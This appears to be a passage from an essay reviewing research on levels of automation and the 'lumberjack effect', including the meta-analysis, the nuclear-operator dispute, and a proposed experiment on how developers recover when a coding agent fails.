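The meta-analysis divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The amount of work a machine does can vary within each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it may offer a list of options, act unless the person objects, or act without the person's input. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within a stage, works at later stages, or both.

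A coding agent that only lists the files mentioning the old accounts works at the first stage. If it also explains which customers depend on those files, it reaches the second. It reaches the third when it decides to drop the old accounts, and the fourth when it edits the code. Slides hosted by NASA reduce the scheme to two questions, "what's going on" for the first two stages and "what do we do?" for the last two.

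Degrees of automation can be ranked, but there is no unit for measuring how far apart they are. Some pairs of systems can't even be ranked. For example, one agent might analyse a problem thoroughly but recommend nothing, while another barely analyses it but suggests a fix. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

### What the 18 experiments found

The experiments measured performance in very different ways, so the meta-analysis converted each result to a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. It compares every pair of conditions in an experiment:

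tau = (pairs where more automation did better − pairs where it did worse) / √(pairs that differ in automation × pairs that differ in performance)

Tau is 1 if performance improved with every increase in automation and −1 if it worsened with every increase. Suppose people recover equally well after low and medium automation fails, but significantly worse after high automation fails. All three pairs of conditions differ in automation, and two also differ in performance, which is worse at the higher level of automation in both. Tau is then −2/√(3 × 2) = −0.82.

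| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit of automation is better established than the harm. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. The average effect is statistically significant in a one-sided test for harm (p = 0.03), but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two.

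Tau also doesn't reflect the size of an effect. An extra second of recovery time counts as much as an extra ten minutes if both differences are statistically significant. Nonsignificant differences counted as ties, so the analysis may have missed real effects in small experiments.

The best-known conclusion of the meta-analysis is that the danger increases sharply when the machine begins to choose actions. In six experiments comparing systems that choose actions with systems that don't, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The suggested explanation is that people who choose actions themselves remember the situation better, and so are better prepared to take over.

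But that −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery after a failure. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and both used students. The explanation is plausible, but two experiments aren't enough to show that the line matters in every kind of work.

### Licensed operators in a realistic simulator

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the 18 experiments provide little evidence about complex work. Only four had participants who were not students, and one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Of the four, only a study of air traffic controllers seems to have measured recovery from a failure. In that study, the degree of automation made no difference on any measure.

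In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning then published results from licensed nuclear plant operators. Crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, with a computerised system that helped them carry out test procedures. They used four versions of the system, from fully manual to highly automated. In the critical scenarios, a valve failed to close, and the researchers measured how well the crews dealt with it.

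According to Wickens and colleagues, the crews handled the fault about equally well in every version, and their measured situation awareness improved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning had already reported early figures, apparently from the same experiment, in which situation awareness rose with each increase in automation (a tau of 1) and workload did not change. They concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

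*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by the same two researchers, had already raised these doubts, describing four studies "on the road to disillusionment". It lists procedure automation experiments from 2001 and 2002, so the published data may be much older than the paper. The experiment was also not designed to test the lumberjack effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning also question the idea of a single scale. They quote a report for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had begun with fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust on and off separately, and the combinations can't be ranked in a single order from less to more automation. The results from Casner and colleagues fit this description, since their pilots held their speed worst with only one of two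 systems switched off. Coding agents fit it too, since a user may let one edit files freely but make it ask before it uses the network.

### Whether it was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues raise five objections. The most serious is that the automation never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, and the system helping the crew kept working. Extra automation might well help people handle a fault outside the automation. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to stop or recommend a wrong step.

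If a server breaks while the developer's agent is working properly, a more capable agent probably helps her repair it. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is about this kind of situation. But if the agent has counted the old accounts in the wrong database, its capability may be the reason she didn't check. The takeover findings are mostly about this second kind of situation, where the automation itself has failed.

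Wickens and colleagues also dispute the measure of situation awareness because it partly tests general knowledge. Operators had to say how important different readings were in the current state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, just as the developer can know that the old accounts matter without knowing whether the new code supports them.

Operators reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight. The operators may have noticed a real loss that the other measures missed. Or they may have felt less involved but still coped well, which would fit the view that training protects against the effect.

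The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine work and failures. It had only eight crews in each condition. A simple test that only counts how many crews did worse with high automation than without it would reach significance only if all eight did. If each crew had a 70% chance of doing worse, that would happen about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). The real analysis used finer measurements and would have been more sensitive, but failing to find an effect with eight crews is still weak evidence that there is none.

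In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and still cautioned designers that evidence for the model in complex work is lacking.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that the meta-analysis contained almost nothing on how experts recover, and its authors accept that it lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. But Jamieson and Skraaning have not shown that the lumberjack effect disappears among experts, because the experts they studied never faced failed automation. Wickens and colleagues, who are defending their own model, call the evidence "ambiguous" and ask for more experiments like the one they criticise. The lumberjack effect is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for complex work, with very little direct evidence for or against it.

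### Which side agent users resemble

A person who uses an agent resembles neither the students nor the plant operators very closely.

| | Students in experiments | Licensed operators | Office workers with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of the task | Usually hours | Usually years | Often years, but little with agents |
| Preparation for failed automation | No special training in the 18 experiments | Procedures and simulator practice | Usually none |
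| People to help | Usually none | A crew | Usually none at first |
| Typical failure | The automation breaks down | In the 2019 experiment, a valve sticks | The agent stops, or makes a mistake and carries on |

Some of these differences should make the effect stronger for office workers than for operators. A crew member may notice what a colleague has missed, and a written procedure gives people something to do before they understand the fault. The developer has neither a crew nor a written procedure when her agent stops with nineteen files changed. Her agent also chooses and carries out actions, and the two student experiments found the most harm with automation of that kind.

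The experiments in the meta-analysis may also underestimate how hard it is to recover when an agent finishes with a false result. In those experiments, people resumed a task by hand after the automation had completely broken down, which they could hardly overlook. An agent that stops creates a similar situation, but a person who receives a false result must first discover the failure.

Other differences should weaken the effect. The developer may know her company's program far better than a student knows a simulated factory, and she can usually take as long as she needs. She can also give the unfinished task to another agent instead of returning to manual work, though that agent may inherit the first one's mistake. Most of the older experiments had no equivalent option.

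Clearer displays might help. According to the NASA slides, letting people see what the automation is doing (transparency) reduces the harm from failures. The 2014 meta-analysis found no effect of display design, but it had too few experiments to rule one out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' improved display did not help people catch more errors either.

### An experiment with four versions of one agent

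Researchers could test the effect directly by giving developers the login task with one of four versions of the same agent.

| Version | What the agent does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the relevant files and counts the old accounts | Works out what depends on them, decides and edits |
| 2 | Also explains which code and customers are affected | Decides what to change and edits |
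| 3 | Also decides what to change | Edits |
| 4 | Also edits the code | Reviews the result |

In a third of sessions, nothing would go wrong. These sessions would measure routine performance, which Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment did not do. In another third, the agent would stop halfway and leave accurate notes, and the developer would have to finish. In the rest, the agent would also stop halfway, but its count of zero old accounts would be wrong because it came from the test database. Every version would make the same false count, so only the amount of work the agent did would differ. The agent itself would cause the fault, which answers the main objection to the simulator experiment.

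Each developer should take part only once, because someone who has found one planted mistake will look for the next.

The main outcome should be the program's final state. Researchers would check whether the 2,300 customers could still log in, how long the developer took, and whether she had undone any correct work. They could also ask her about the situation at the handover, but her answers should not replace measures of recovery. Human factors researchers still disagree about how well measures of situation awareness predict performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends the concept of situation awareness and rejects claims by Bakdash and colleagues that these measures are only weakly related to performance.

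The lumberjack effect predicts that developers with version 4 will be fastest when the agent works and recover worst when it fails. If choosing actions is what protects people, recovery should drop most between versions 2 and 3. If 60% of developers with version 2 found the false count and 30% with version 3 did, a study would need about 42 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a drop from 60% to 45% would take about 173 in each group, and eight would be far too few in either case.

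A follow-up study could give the unfinished work to colleagues who had never seen it. If version 4 harms recovery because the developer loses track of the task, the version should matter much less for colleagues, since they all start out unfamiliar with the task. If colleagues also do worse after version 4, the cause is more likely to be the state of the files or the notes.

Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment with other participants, such as students, and office workers doing a task from their own jobs. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, did something similar in its control-room research, running three large experiments with novices and then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. With AI agents, this comparison would show whether cheap experiments on students predict what happens to professionals, which neither side of the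 lumberjack dispute has been able to establish.

Even a clear lumberjack effect would not mean that people should automate less. If p is the share of tasks on which the agent fails, B is what the extra automation saves on a good task and L is the extra loss on a failed one, the two balance when

p = B / (B + L)

Suppose version 4 saves an hour of the developer's time, worth $80, when it works. If a failure only means another twenty minutes of recovery, worth about $27, version 4 is worth using unless it fails on more than 75% of tasks. But suppose she also becomes 30 percentage points more likely to miss a mistake that costs $10,000. That adds an expected loss of $3,000 per failed task, so version 4 is no longer worth using if it fails on more than 2.6% of tasks.
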